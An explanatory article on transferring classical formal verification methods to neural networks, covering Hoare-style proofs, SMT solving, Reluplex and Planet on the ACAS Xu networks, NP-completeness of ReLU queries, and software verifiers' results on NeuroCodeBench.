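# Which classical formal methods transferred to verifying neural networks, and which did not

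## What does it mean to verify a program, and what does it mean to verify a neural network?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program or hardware design meets a stated requirement on every input it can receive. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries, whereas one proof can cover infinitely many. Since about 2010, researchers have also tried to verify neural networks, starting with methods developed for code. A network's behaviour depends on numbers set by a training procedure rather than on instructions written by a programmer.

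### A proof about a three-line program

A requirement on a program usually has two parts. The precondition is a condition on the inputs, and the postcondition is a condition on the result. The claim to prove is that whenever the precondition holds before the code runs, the postcondition holds afterwards. The British computer scientist Tony Hoare published rules for such proofs in 1969. The following program puts the larger of two numbers, a and b, into m:

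```
d := a - b
if d < 0 then d := 0
m := b + d
```

Suppose the precondition is that a and b are both at most 10, and the postcondition is that m is at most 10. The proof works backwards from the last line, which sets m to b + d. The postcondition will therefore hold if b + d is at most 10 just before that line. The second line creates two cases. If d is negative, the line sets d to 0, so we need to show that b is at most 10. If d is zero or more, the line does nothing, so b + d must still be at most 10. The first line set d to a − b, so b + d equals a, and we need to show that a is at most 10. The precondition guarantees both facts, which completes the proof without running the program.

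If we change the postcondition to "m is at most 9", the claim becomes false, because the inputs a = 10 and b = 0 satisfy the precondition but give m = 10. An input that satisfies the precondition but leads to a result that violates the postcondition is called a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the claim.

### A network as a function, and the question to ask about it

A feedforward neural network is a function that transforms one list of numbers into another through a fixed sequence of layers. Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), define a layer by a matrix of weights A, a list of constants b (the biases) and an activation function g. The layer turns its input v into g(Av + b) and passes the result to the next layer. In a ReLU network, g is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), though some layers, usually the last, omit it and output Av + b. The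 components of the layers between input and output are called hidden units. A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive, in which case it passes that input on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. A unit is unstable if it is active for some of the network inputs under consideration and inactive for others.

ReLU does exactly what the second line of the program above does, and in fact a small network can compute the same function as the whole program. Bollig gives one with three hidden units:

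ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) = max(x1, x2)

The first term corresponds to d, and the other two together equal x2. Bollig then keeps the same layout but changes the weights to less tidy values such as 0.33 and 1.13. The new network returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 92.79 for the inputs 4 and 93. It seems to compute something close to the maximum, though this is hard to tell from the weights. Trained networks look like this second example, so requirements on them mostly concern their inputs and outputs.

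Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the standard requirement as a formula:

for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))

Here f is the network, P is a precondition on its inputs and Q is a postcondition on its outputs. A verification query is the question of whether this formula is true, that is, whether every input that satisfies P leads to an output that satisfies Q. Most verifiers expect P and Q to be linear, meaning they compare weighted sums of the variables with constants. The formula has the same form as the claim about the three-line program, with the network in place of the code. It can still be very hard to decide, because even simple queries about ReLU networks are NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in the worst case.

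Verifiers usually look for a counterexample, an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. A tool returns "sat" (satisfiable) if it finds that a counterexample exists, and "unsat" if it concludes that there is none, which would mean the property holds.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A software verifier proves properties of program code, and a network verifier answers verification queries about neural networks. Either kind of verifier is sound if it never answers "proved" when the property is false. A tool that answers "unknown" to every query is therefore sound, but useless. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always answers "proved" or produces a real counterexample.

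Real tools differ in both respects. Many compete each year at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which has run since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), covers the latest round, in which SobolBox was an entrant. SobolBox samples many inputs, then uses numerical optimisation to find the highest and lowest network outputs it can. If these outputs satisfy the postcondition, it returns "unsat". The search may miss an input that violates the postcondition, so the tool's own description calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

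SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the same competition, has the opposite weakness. It first searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it uses bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on the network's values layer by layer. The final bounds enclose every output the network can produce, but they may be much wider than the true range. SuperSimple returns "unsat" if the bounds are tight enough to rule out a violation, and "unknown" otherwise. It is therefore incomplete, though it is sound if rounding errors are ignored.

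A verifier can be both sound and complete. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a description of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, whose developers claim that it is sound in general and complete for ReLU networks. But completeness guarantees an answer only "given enough time", and every query in the competition has a time limit. A complete tool that runs out of time scores zero, as does an incomplete tool that answers "unknown". Soundness counts for more, since a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must support it with a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on that input to check whether the output breaks the postcondition.

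### The ACAS Xu networks

The oldest widely used benchmark for network verifiers comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to turn to avoid collisions. Its developers had computed the advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about the memory of certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained a set of networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used these networks to test a new verifier, and tool builders have used them ever since.

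There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. Its five inputs are

- the distance to the other aircraft, the "intruder";
- the direction in which the intruder lies;
- the intruder's heading relative to that of the aircraft itself;
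- the aircraft's own speed;
- the intruder's speed.

Its five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

The networks come with ten properties. Cordeiro and colleagues, who count nine, trace them to the engineers who designed the system. Property 3 is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". To turn this into a verification query, Katz and colleagues had to define it numerically. The precondition is that the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead and on a nearly opposite heading, with the aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The postcondition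 is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. They proved the property for all 42 networks they tried it on.

Property 8 was false. It requires a single network to advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". The verifier found an input on which the network advised neither. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, and Katz and colleagues reported that retraining would address it.

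They also checked local robustness, which means that no change to a given input, up to a stated size, changes the network's answer. For the first of five inputs they picked, the verifier found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advisory, and proved that no change of at most 0.025 could.

The competition still includes these networks. Tools check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six properties on one network, for a total of 186 queries. The original runs took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 a tool had 116 seconds for each query.

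### A toy network

Three hundred units are too many to follow by hand. The toy network below has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, two hidden units and one output y:

h1 = x1 + x2

h2 = x1 − x2

y = ReLU(h1) + ReLU(h2)

The property to prove is that y ≤ 2.5 whenever both inputs lie between −1 and 1. In the verification query, P is the condition on the inputs and Q is the condition on y. Both units are unstable because h1 and h2 each range from −2 to 2, so each unit is active for some inputs and inactive for others.

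With only two units, a person can settle the query by going through the cases.

| Unit h1 | Unit h2 | y equals | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 | at most 2 |
| inactive | active | x1 − x2 | at most 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2, which the network reaches whenever x1 = 1, for any value of x2. The property holds with a margin of 0.5, so an approximate method can be somewhat imprecise and still prove it. If the property were "y is at most 1.9", the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 would be a counterexample. Checking every case is sound and complete, but the number of cases can double with each additional unit.

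### The classical methods and the four verdicts

Much of the work in formal methods over the past decades has gone into avoiding enumeration of this sort, or into proving things that enumeration cannot reach. The main methods are these:

- SMT solving (for "satisfiability modulo theories") decides logical formulas over arithmetic by combining a search over true/false choices with an arithmetic procedure.
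- Abstract interpretation runs a computation on simple shapes, such as boxes, that enclose all the values it can take; a family of such shapes is an abstract domain.
- Branch and bound computes a bound on the answer and splits the problem into cases wherever the bound is too loose to decide.
- A proof certificate is a record of a verifier's reasoning that a separate and simpler program can check.
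- Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, verifies a simplified system and adds detail whenever the counterexample turns out not to be real.
- Reachability analysis computes or encloses the reachable set, which is the set of all states a system can be in after a given time, from a given set of starting states.
- Proof by inductive invariant relies on a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, and that therefore holds for ever.
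- Compositional proof, often in the form of assume-guarantee reasoning, proves each part of a system under an assumption that the other parts provably satisfy.
- Formal specification states in a precise language what a system must do.
- Proof reuse keeps whatever a change to the system leaves valid in an earlier proof.
- Program analysis examines source code for errors, typically without running it.

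Applying one of these methods to neural networks can have four outcomes. A method has *carried over nearly intact* if the procedure used on programs also works on networks, with little more than a new way of writing down the problem. It has *carried over after being rebuilt* if its central idea and guarantee survive, but researchers had to replace much of the machinery to make it useful. It *works only in restricted settings* if it gives sound answers for a narrow range of network sizes, designs or properties, but fails or takes too long outside that range. It has *no working counterpart yet* if there are at most proposals and prototypes that don't do for networks what the method does for programs.

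The border between the two middle verdicts is partly a matter of judgement, because it depends on which networks one cares about. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters (weights and biases), while the largest image classifier in the 2026 competition has 138 million, according to Ladner and colleagues. A method can therefore do well on ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark, and still be far from handling the largest networks.

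## How does a trained network differ from a program as a thing to verify?

The three-line program and the toy network look much alike, but larger programs have loops, data structures and named parts, while larger networks have more units of the same kind. These differences make a network easier to verify than a program in some ways and harder in others.

### What a feedforward network lacks

Loops and recursion cause much of the difficulty in program verification. If the number of times a loop runs depends on the input, the program may have infinitely many paths, and a proof needs a general argument that covers them all. No algorithm can find such an argument for every program. A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that any software verifier will, on some programs, stop without an answer, run for ever or return a wrong answer.

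A feedforward network has a fixed number of layers, so it always halts. C code that computes a network does contain loops, for instance over the rows of a weight matrix, but the number of repetitions is known in advance, so a verifier can replace each loop with copies of its body. Networks that feed results back into themselves are harder in this respect. According to *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021), the question for a program is how long a path from one state to another may be, while for a network the number of layers settles that and the difficulty comes from the width of the continuous space of values.

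A network, considered as a mathematical function, also has no pointers or memory to model. A software verifier has to model how a program allocates, reads and frees memory, and work out when two pointers refer to the same location.

A query with linear conditions about a ReLU network is decidable, meaning some algorithm answers every such query correctly in finite time. Once we fix which units are active, the network becomes linear, and the search for a counterexample is a linear program, a system of linear inequalities that known algorithms solve in polynomial time. There are finitely many activation patterns (combinations of active and inactive units), so an algorithm can settle the query by checking them all, as with the toy network.

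### What makes a network harder

That procedure is practical only for tiny networks. With n unstable units there are up to 2^n activation patterns, so the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network allow up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. The real number is usually far smaller, because many units are stable on the inputs in question and many patterns can't be produced by any input. A program with 300 "if" statements in a row also allows 2^300 paths, but most of those statements usually have no bearing on the property being verified.

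Most software verifiers exploit this by slicing, which removes all code that cannot affect the property (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*). Slicing removes little from a network, because every unit in a fully connected layer feeds every unit of the next layer unless the weight between them is exactly zero. Nearly all units therefore influence every output. In the toy network, for example, y depends on both hidden units, so removing either one would change the function.

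Networks also usually have too many possible inputs to check one by one. A single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough that Manino and colleagues could check certain one-input networks by trying every value in the relevant range. Two such inputs have about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations, and the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network have about 10^48. Kaulen and colleagues report that the largest image classifier in the 2025 competition takes 150,528 inputs. Programs can have large inputs too, but a program that copies a file handles every byte the same way, so an argument about one byte covers them all. In a fully connected network, each input has its own weights, so an argument about one input doesn't automatically cover the others.

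Finally, the parts of a trained network have no stated purpose. In the three-line program, d is the amount by which a exceeds b, or zero, and a proof can use that fact as an intermediate step. Larger programs have named functions, sometimes with contracts that state what each function requires and guarantees. A verifier can check a function against its contract once and then rely on the contract wherever the program calls the function. Nobody decided what a given hidden unit should compute, so it has no contract to check. Often nobody has written down what the whole network should do, either. Only the code around the weights has a purpose that its author chose. For example, a programmer can require that a linear layer return its input unchanged when its weights form the identity matrix.

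### Why the query is NP-complete

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so it is unlikely that any algorithm can avoid searching through the patterns in the worst case. An NP-complete problem is both in NP and NP-hard. A problem is in NP if a short piece of evidence lets us check a "yes" answer quickly. It is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

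Katz and colleagues (2017) used the counterexample itself as the evidence, since running the network on it is a quick check. Sälzer and Lange object that this argument doesn't guarantee that a counterexample exists whose numbers have reasonably few digits. They instead use the activation pattern as the evidence, because a linear program can then quickly settle whether a matching counterexample exists. The difficulty comes from the number of ReLU units. If that number stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. The extended version of their work, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that the problem is in NP for any piecewise linear activation function.

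To show that the problem is NP-hard, one turns a problem already known to be hard into a network. The usual choice is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a formula true. The formula consists of clauses, all of which must hold, and each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". Sälzer and Lange use this example, in which the first clause repeats a variable to make up the three:

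(X0 or X1 or X1) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3)

Let the network have an input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. In the encoding that Manino and colleagues adapted from the original proof, each clause becomes one ReLU unit:

u1 = ReLU(1 − x0 − x1)

u2 = ReLU(x0 − x1 + x2 − 1)

u3 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − x3)

Each unit outputs 1 if its clause is false and 0 if the clause is true. For example, the second clause is false only when X0 and X2 are true and X1 is false, and those values give u2 = 1. The network's first output is y1 = 1 − (u1 + u2 + u3), which equals 1 exactly when all three clauses are true.

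So far this works only if every input is 0 or 1, and a precondition made of linear inequalities can confine the inputs to the range from 0 to 1 but cannot exclude the values in between. Those values would ruin the construction. Setting all four inputs to 0.5 makes every unit output 0, so y1 would be 1 whether or not the formula had a solution. The network therefore needs a second output, y2, which adds up the following quantity over all inputs:

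x − ReLU(2x − 1)

This is zero at 0 and 1 and positive between them. With all inputs at 0.5, y2 is 2. The query is whether some input between 0 and 1 gives y1 = 1 and y2 = 0. One such input has X1 and X2 true and X0 and X3 false. In general, such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution, and the network needs only one hidden unit per clause and two per variable. A fast method for all network queries would therefore also be a fast method for 3-SAT.

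The original proof by Katz and colleagues got this second output wrong. They meant their condition to admit only inputs very close to 0 or 1, but every input between 0 and 1 satisfies it. They later fixed the error, as did Sälzer and Lange, who also found that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Sälzer and Lange say the remaining conditions on the weights are easily met in practice.

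NP-completeness describes the worst case, however, and predicts little about the networks people want to verify. Program verification is undecidable, which is worse, yet companies routinely use software verifiers on industrial code. Edoardo Manino turned the 3-SAT construction into a competition benchmark called SAT ReLU, with 100 random formulas of up to 100 variables. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025, three of the seven tools solved every instance and the others solved between 10 and 59.

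### Software verifiers on network code

If a network is a simple kind of program, the most direct way to transfer formal methods is to write the network in C and give it to an existing software verifier. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Software verifiers can model this floating-point arithmetic bit by bit, which is an advantage over most network verifiers, which treat numbers as exact.

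The activation function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), illustrates why that matters. It never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic, but it sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic, as an example from Manino and colleagues shows. For x = 15 the result is exactly 0.9375. If x is larger by about 0.0000029, the denominator should be about 16.0000029, but 32-bit arithmetic can't represent that number and rounds it up to about 16.0000038. The denominator has then grown proportionally more than the numerator, so the result falls to about 0.93749994. A correct proof in exact arithmetic that SoftSign never decreases would therefore not hold for the code. Such rounding errors can also invalidate proofs about whole networks.

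Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to test how well software verifiers handle neural network code. It contains 912 C programs, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property to check, which holds in 450 cases and fails in 462. They established most of these answers by exhaustive testing or by designing the task around a known answer. For 125 of the cases where the property is said to hold, they relied on network verifiers that assume exact arithmetic, so some of those answers may be wrong for the C code.

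Eight tools ran unmodified, with the settings their developers had chosen for the 2024 edition of SV-COMP, the main competition for software verifiers. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time per task. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest.

| Category | What the code computes | Tasks | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
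| Neural layers | one layer with 2 to 10 values | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | one function, such as SoftSign | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Maths functions | exponential, sine, square root and others | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | networks whose output cannot change faster than their input | 108 | 9.8% | 0% |
| SAT ReLU networks | logical formulas, encoded as above | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
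| Polynomial approximation | an approximation of a curve | 96 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Hopfield networks | the restoration of a corrupted pattern | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | control decisions, for example for docking a spacecraft | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Probability density | the likely paths of a moving system | 35 | 0% | 0% |

The tools varied widely around the averages. CBMC produced 371 correct verdicts, nearly half the total, but also 121 incorrect ones. ESBMC had 162 correct verdicts and none incorrect, while Pinaka had 115 correct and 82 incorrect. None of the other five reached 50 correct verdicts. (The paper's authors all help develop ESBMC, though they say they treated it as an external tool.) Nearly all the errors were false alarms, or reports of violations that do not exist. The exception was PeSCo, which declared ten faulty programs safe and so was unsound. Some correct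 verdicts may be luck, since a tool guessing at random would be right about half the time.

Verifiers had made worse errors on an earlier version of the benchmark. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues, 2023) tested six leading software verifiers on 607 properties, and all six gave a large share of incorrect verdicts. SV-COMP adopted the benchmark for 2024, and developers fixed many of the errors before the competition. On version 2.0, the 2023 release of ESBMC gave 436 correct and 295 incorrect verdicts, partly because a bug led it to call far too many programs safe. The 2024 release gave no incorrect verdicts, but only 162 correct ones. The 2018 release gave 110 correct and 83 incorrect verdicts, while the 2026 release gave 114 correct and none incorrect. Over those eight years, ESBMC became much more trustworthy on network code, but it does not solve noticeably more of it.

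### Network structure or floating-point arithmetic?

These failures have several causes, some of which are not specific to neural networks. For example, the C standard long left the exact results of mathematics library functions, such as the exponential, to each implementation. Several verifiers reject code that calls these functions. CBMC instead models most of them as returning any number, sometimes within a plausible range, which causes false alarms. The problem affects 180 of the 912 tasks, including all those on maths functions and 77% of those on activation functions, the two categories with the highest error rates.

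Manino and colleagues therefore added the source code of the library functions to each task. With one library, MUSL, CBMC's incorrect verdicts fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5. But the tools now had more code to analyse, and three of them returned "unknown" on every task. Across all eight tools, incorrect verdicts fell from 225 to 95 and correct ones from 793 to 716. The missing library code therefore explains many of the incorrect verdicts, but few of the cases where a tool gave no verdict.

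It cannot explain the results on ReLU networks, whose code needs none of these functions. Yet in the five categories that consist of ReLU networks, the average rate of correct verdicts is below 10%. Size clearly affects these results. ESBMC solved 16 of the 108 tasks on Lipschitz-bounded networks, and ten of those 16 were on the smallest networks, whose layers are four units wide. On wider networks, it found some counterexamples but completed no proofs. On SAT ReLU, it solved every task with five variables, four tasks with eight, and none with more.

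It is harder to say how much of this is due to activation patterns and how much to bit-precise arithmetic. SAT ReLU offers the closest comparison, because network verifiers have been tested on the same construction. Three of them solved all their instances, while the software verifiers solved 7.6% on average. The formulas, time limits and hardware differed, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain all of it. The weights in these networks are small whole numbers, so rounding has little to do with whether the property holds. A bit-precise tool must still represent every addition and multiplication as operations on individual bits, which takes a lot of computation. Manino and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which software verifiers could not prove that two matrix-multiplication algorithms were equivalent once the arrays exceeded 10 × 10 × 10. Matrix multiplication involves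 no ReLU units, so these tools can fail on arithmetic alone.

The network verifiers that did well on SAT ReLU use different arithmetic from the software verifiers, but they also use algorithms designed for layers of ReLU units. Isolating the effect of arithmetic would require running one algorithm on the same networks in both exact and floating-point arithmetic, and NeuroCodeBench does not include such a run. The most likely explanation is that the activation patterns make the problem hard for both kinds of verifier, and that bit-precise arithmetic greatly lowers the size at which it becomes unmanageable. Manino and colleagues plan to adapt two techniques from network verifiers, branch and bound and linear approximation, to floating-point code.

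## Did SMT solving carry over to neural networks?

The general scheme of SMT solving carried over to neural networks, but the tools that succeeded replaced large parts of the solver. A verification query about a network becomes a formula in almost the same way as one about a program. However, existing SMT solvers failed on these formulas even at quite small sizes.

### How an SMT solver checks a program

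ESBMC, one of the software verifiers in the previous section, translates a program and the negation of its property into a formula, then asks an SMT solver to look for values that satisfy it, which would be a counterexample. For the three-line program in the first section, all of the following conditions must be true together:

- a ≤ 10 and b ≤ 10 (the precondition)
- d = a − b (the first line)
- (d < 0 and e = 0) or (d ≥ 0 and e = d) (the second line)
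- m = b + e (the third line)
- m > 10 (the negated postcondition)

The new name e is necessary because the program changes d, whereas a variable in a formula has only one value.

The solver's two main components are a SAT solver, which searches for solutions to formulas made up of true/false variables, and an arithmetic procedure. The SAT solver treats each equation or inequality as a true/false variable and ignores the arithmetic. Suppose it picks the case d < 0 and e = 0. The arithmetic procedure then looks for numbers that satisfy everything picked so far. There are none, because m would equal b, which is at most 10. The SAT solver rules out this combination and tries the other case, which also fails because m would equal a, and a is at most 10 too. No cases remain, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the property holds.

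This design is called DPLL(T), where T is the theory the second component handles. Here T is linear arithmetic over the real numbers, and the usual procedure for it is the simplex method from linear programming.

### The same encoding for a network

In a network, each hidden unit gets two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after. If r1 and r2 are the outputs of the two hidden units, the query about the toy network becomes:

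- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- h1 = x1 + x2
- h2 = x1 − x2
- (h1 ≥ 0 and r1 = h1) or (h1 < 0 and r1 = 0)
- (h2 ≥ 0 and r2 = h2) or (h2 < 0 and r2 = 0)
- y = r1 + r2
- y > 2.5

Larger networks are encoded the same way, with a linear equation for each unit and a two-case "or" for each ReLU. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, Katz and colleagues wrote each ReLU as a single if-then-else expression. The competition's properties are written in VNN-LIB, which, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain, is a subset of SMT-LIB's fragment for linear real arithmetic.

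Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, also handle properties that combine several inequalities with "and" and "or". They add layers to the end of the network that compute the property, so the verifier only has to check whether a single output is always positive.

To prove the toy property, a solver has to rule out y > 2.5 for each of the four activation patterns in the first section's table. If both units are active, y > 2.5 requires x1 > 1.25, which contradicts x1 ≤ 1. If only one is active, adding the limits on x1 and x2 gives y ≤ 2, and if neither is active, y = 0. Simplex can find each contradiction.

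### Why standard solvers struggled

A solver may have to visit many cases, because an "or" gives the arithmetic procedure no information until the SAT solver has decided it. Suppose the solver has made the toy network's first unit inactive, so that r1 = 0, but has not yet decided the second. Nothing yet connects r2 to h2, so r2 could be 3, and the arithmetic procedure can't yet rule out y > 2.5. The solver finds the contradiction only after it has decided the second unit as well. In a network with 300 units, it may have to decide many of them before it can rule anything out.

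Katz and colleagues measured the effect on two ACAS Xu networks. They gave each solver eight simple queries and up to four hours per query to determine whether some output could reach a given value. The correct answer was "yes" for all eight.

| Solver | Type | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | SMT | 0 | – |
| Z3 | SMT | 0 | – |
| Yices | SMT | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
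| MathSAT | SMT | 2 | 34 minutes and 2.7 hours |
| Gurobi | linear and mixed-integer programming | 3 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | SMT, built for ReLU networks | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

*Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Katz et al., 2017) attributes the SMT solvers' poor results to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic, which is much slower than floating-point arithmetic. Gurobi's logs showed that it was quick when it could avoid splitting into cases and timed out when it could not. The test covered only eight queries on two networks, and Katz et al. had built the winning tool, Reluplex. But Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, also found Yices and Gurobi too slow for practical use on a different set of networks, at least with the plain encoding.

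### How Reluplex works

Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", makes ReLU part of the theory. The arithmetic procedure can then handle ReLUs directly, so the SAT solver no longer has to split every unit into cases.

Ordinary simplex keeps a set of equations, called the tableau, along with a current value and lower and upper bounds for each variable. The values all start at 0 and always satisfy the equations, but they may be out of bounds. Each equation defines one variable on the left in terms of those on the right. The procedure can change a right-hand variable directly, and the left-hand ones adjust. To change a left-hand variable, it first rearranges the equation to swap that variable with one on the right, which is called a pivot. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable in its equation can move within its own bounds in the direction that would help, the problem has no solution.

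Reluplex adds a list of ReLU pairs, such as (h1, r1), and lets these be wrong temporarily too. It first fixes any variable that is out of bounds, then any pair whose second value is not the ReLU of the first. It can fix a pair by changing either value.

The table shows one possible run on the toy network, for the query "can y be at least 1.9?"

| Step | x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | r1 | r2 | y | Next problem to fix |
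|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 1.9 |
| Raise y; r1 adjusts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | r1 is not ReLU(h1) |
| Raise h1; x1 and h2 adjust | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | x1 is above 1 |
| Lower x1; x2 and h2 adjust | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | r2 is not ReLU(h2) |
| Raise r2; r1 adjusts | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.9 | r1 is not ReLU(h1) |
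| Raise r1; y adjusts | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2 | none |

The procedure has found a real input, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.9, without splitting into cases. Lowering h1 to 1.8 in the last step instead would have raised h2 to 0.2 and broken the second pair again, and repairs can keep undoing one another like this for a long time. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair and, when a pair reaches five, splits on it, trying the unit as active and then as inactive. In the worst case it splits on every unit, so it always finishes but may take exponential time, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

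Reluplex also tightens bounds as it runs, which can make splits unnecessary. In the original toy query, y must exceed 2.5. Since h2 is at most 2, r2 is also at most 2, so r1 must exceed 0.5. Only an active unit has a positive output, so the first unit must be active. The same argument applies to the second. This rules out three of the four cases without splitting, and simplex refutes the fourth. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that once Reluplex had split on about 10% of the units, the bounds determined whether each remaining unit was active.

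To get this speed, they gave up exact arithmetic, which SMT solvers normally use to guarantee soundness. Their tool measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt the tableau if the error exceeded one millionth. They said this increases confidence in the answers but doesn't guarantee soundness.

### The first ACAS Xu results

Earlier SMT work dealt with networks far smaller than the 300-unit ACAS Xu networks. Ehlers cites one study that used networks of 6 nodes and another in which 26 nodes were already challenging, though the networks in both used activation functions that are harder to encode than ReLU. The table gives the results for the ten properties, with times summed over all the networks on which the tool reached that answer.

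| Property | Result | Total time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | proved on 41 networks, no answer on 4 | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | proved on 1, false on 35 | 8 minutes; 23 hours | 88,388; 284,515 |
| 3. No "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | proved on 42 | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
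| 4. No "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly | proved on 42 | 3.5 hours | 23,940 |
| 5. "Strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | proved on 1 | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| 6. "Clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away | proved on 1 | 50 hours | 548,496 |
| 7. No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | no answer on 1 | – | – |
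| 8. "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" if the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left" | false on 1 | 11 hours | 116,697 |
| 9. "Strong left" if an intruder is nearby, even after "weak right" | proved on 1 | 28 hours | 227,002 |
| 10. "Clear of conflict" for a far-away intruder | proved on 1 | 5.5 hours | 88,520 |

Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per solved network for Property 1, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 possible activation patterns. Difficulty depended heavily on the size of the input region. Property 3, which covers a narrow set of encounters, took 11 minutes per network on average. Reluplex never settled Property 7, which covers every direction and heading and distances from zero to 60,760 feet. Local robustness was also manageable because the region is small. Checking robustness over all inputs at once requires two copies of the network in the same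 formula, and Katz and colleagues could prove it only for small networks.

### Planet and the mixed-integer encoding

Ehlers kept more of the standard solver. His tool, Planet, lets a SAT solver choose which units are active and uses linear programs to check the choices. To deal with undecided units, it gives the linear program an approximation of each one. If h lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the output r of the unit satisfies three inequalities:

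r ≥ 0

r ≥ h

r ≤ u·(h − l) / (u − l)

Together, these inequalities describe a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU function between l and u. In the toy network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both units, so the last inequality becomes r ≤ h/2 + 1. Adding this inequality for the two units gives y ≤ x1 + 2, and therefore y ≤ 3. This is too weak to prove y ≤ 2.5, but the relaxation does constrain units the solver has not yet decided. Planet then tightens the bounds on every unit by solving the linear program with the negated property included. For the toy query, this again forces both units to be active.

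When a partial choice of which units are active or inactive is impossible, Planet looks for a small subset of those choices that already causes the conflict, so the SAT solver can rule out many combinations at once. It also checks whether each new choice forces the state of other units.

Ehlers compared the tools on 500 queries about a network that predicts vehicle collisions. Yices and Gurobi were slow on the plain encoding. Both improved greatly once he added Planet's approximation to their input, and Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most queries. In a second test, on a 1,341-node network that classifies handwritten digits, the problem got harder abruptly as the allowed pixel changes grew. Planet needed under two minutes to prove that a certain image of a 3 could not be classified as a 4 if the inner pixels changed by up to 8%. With changes of up to 12%, it had no answer after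 four hours.

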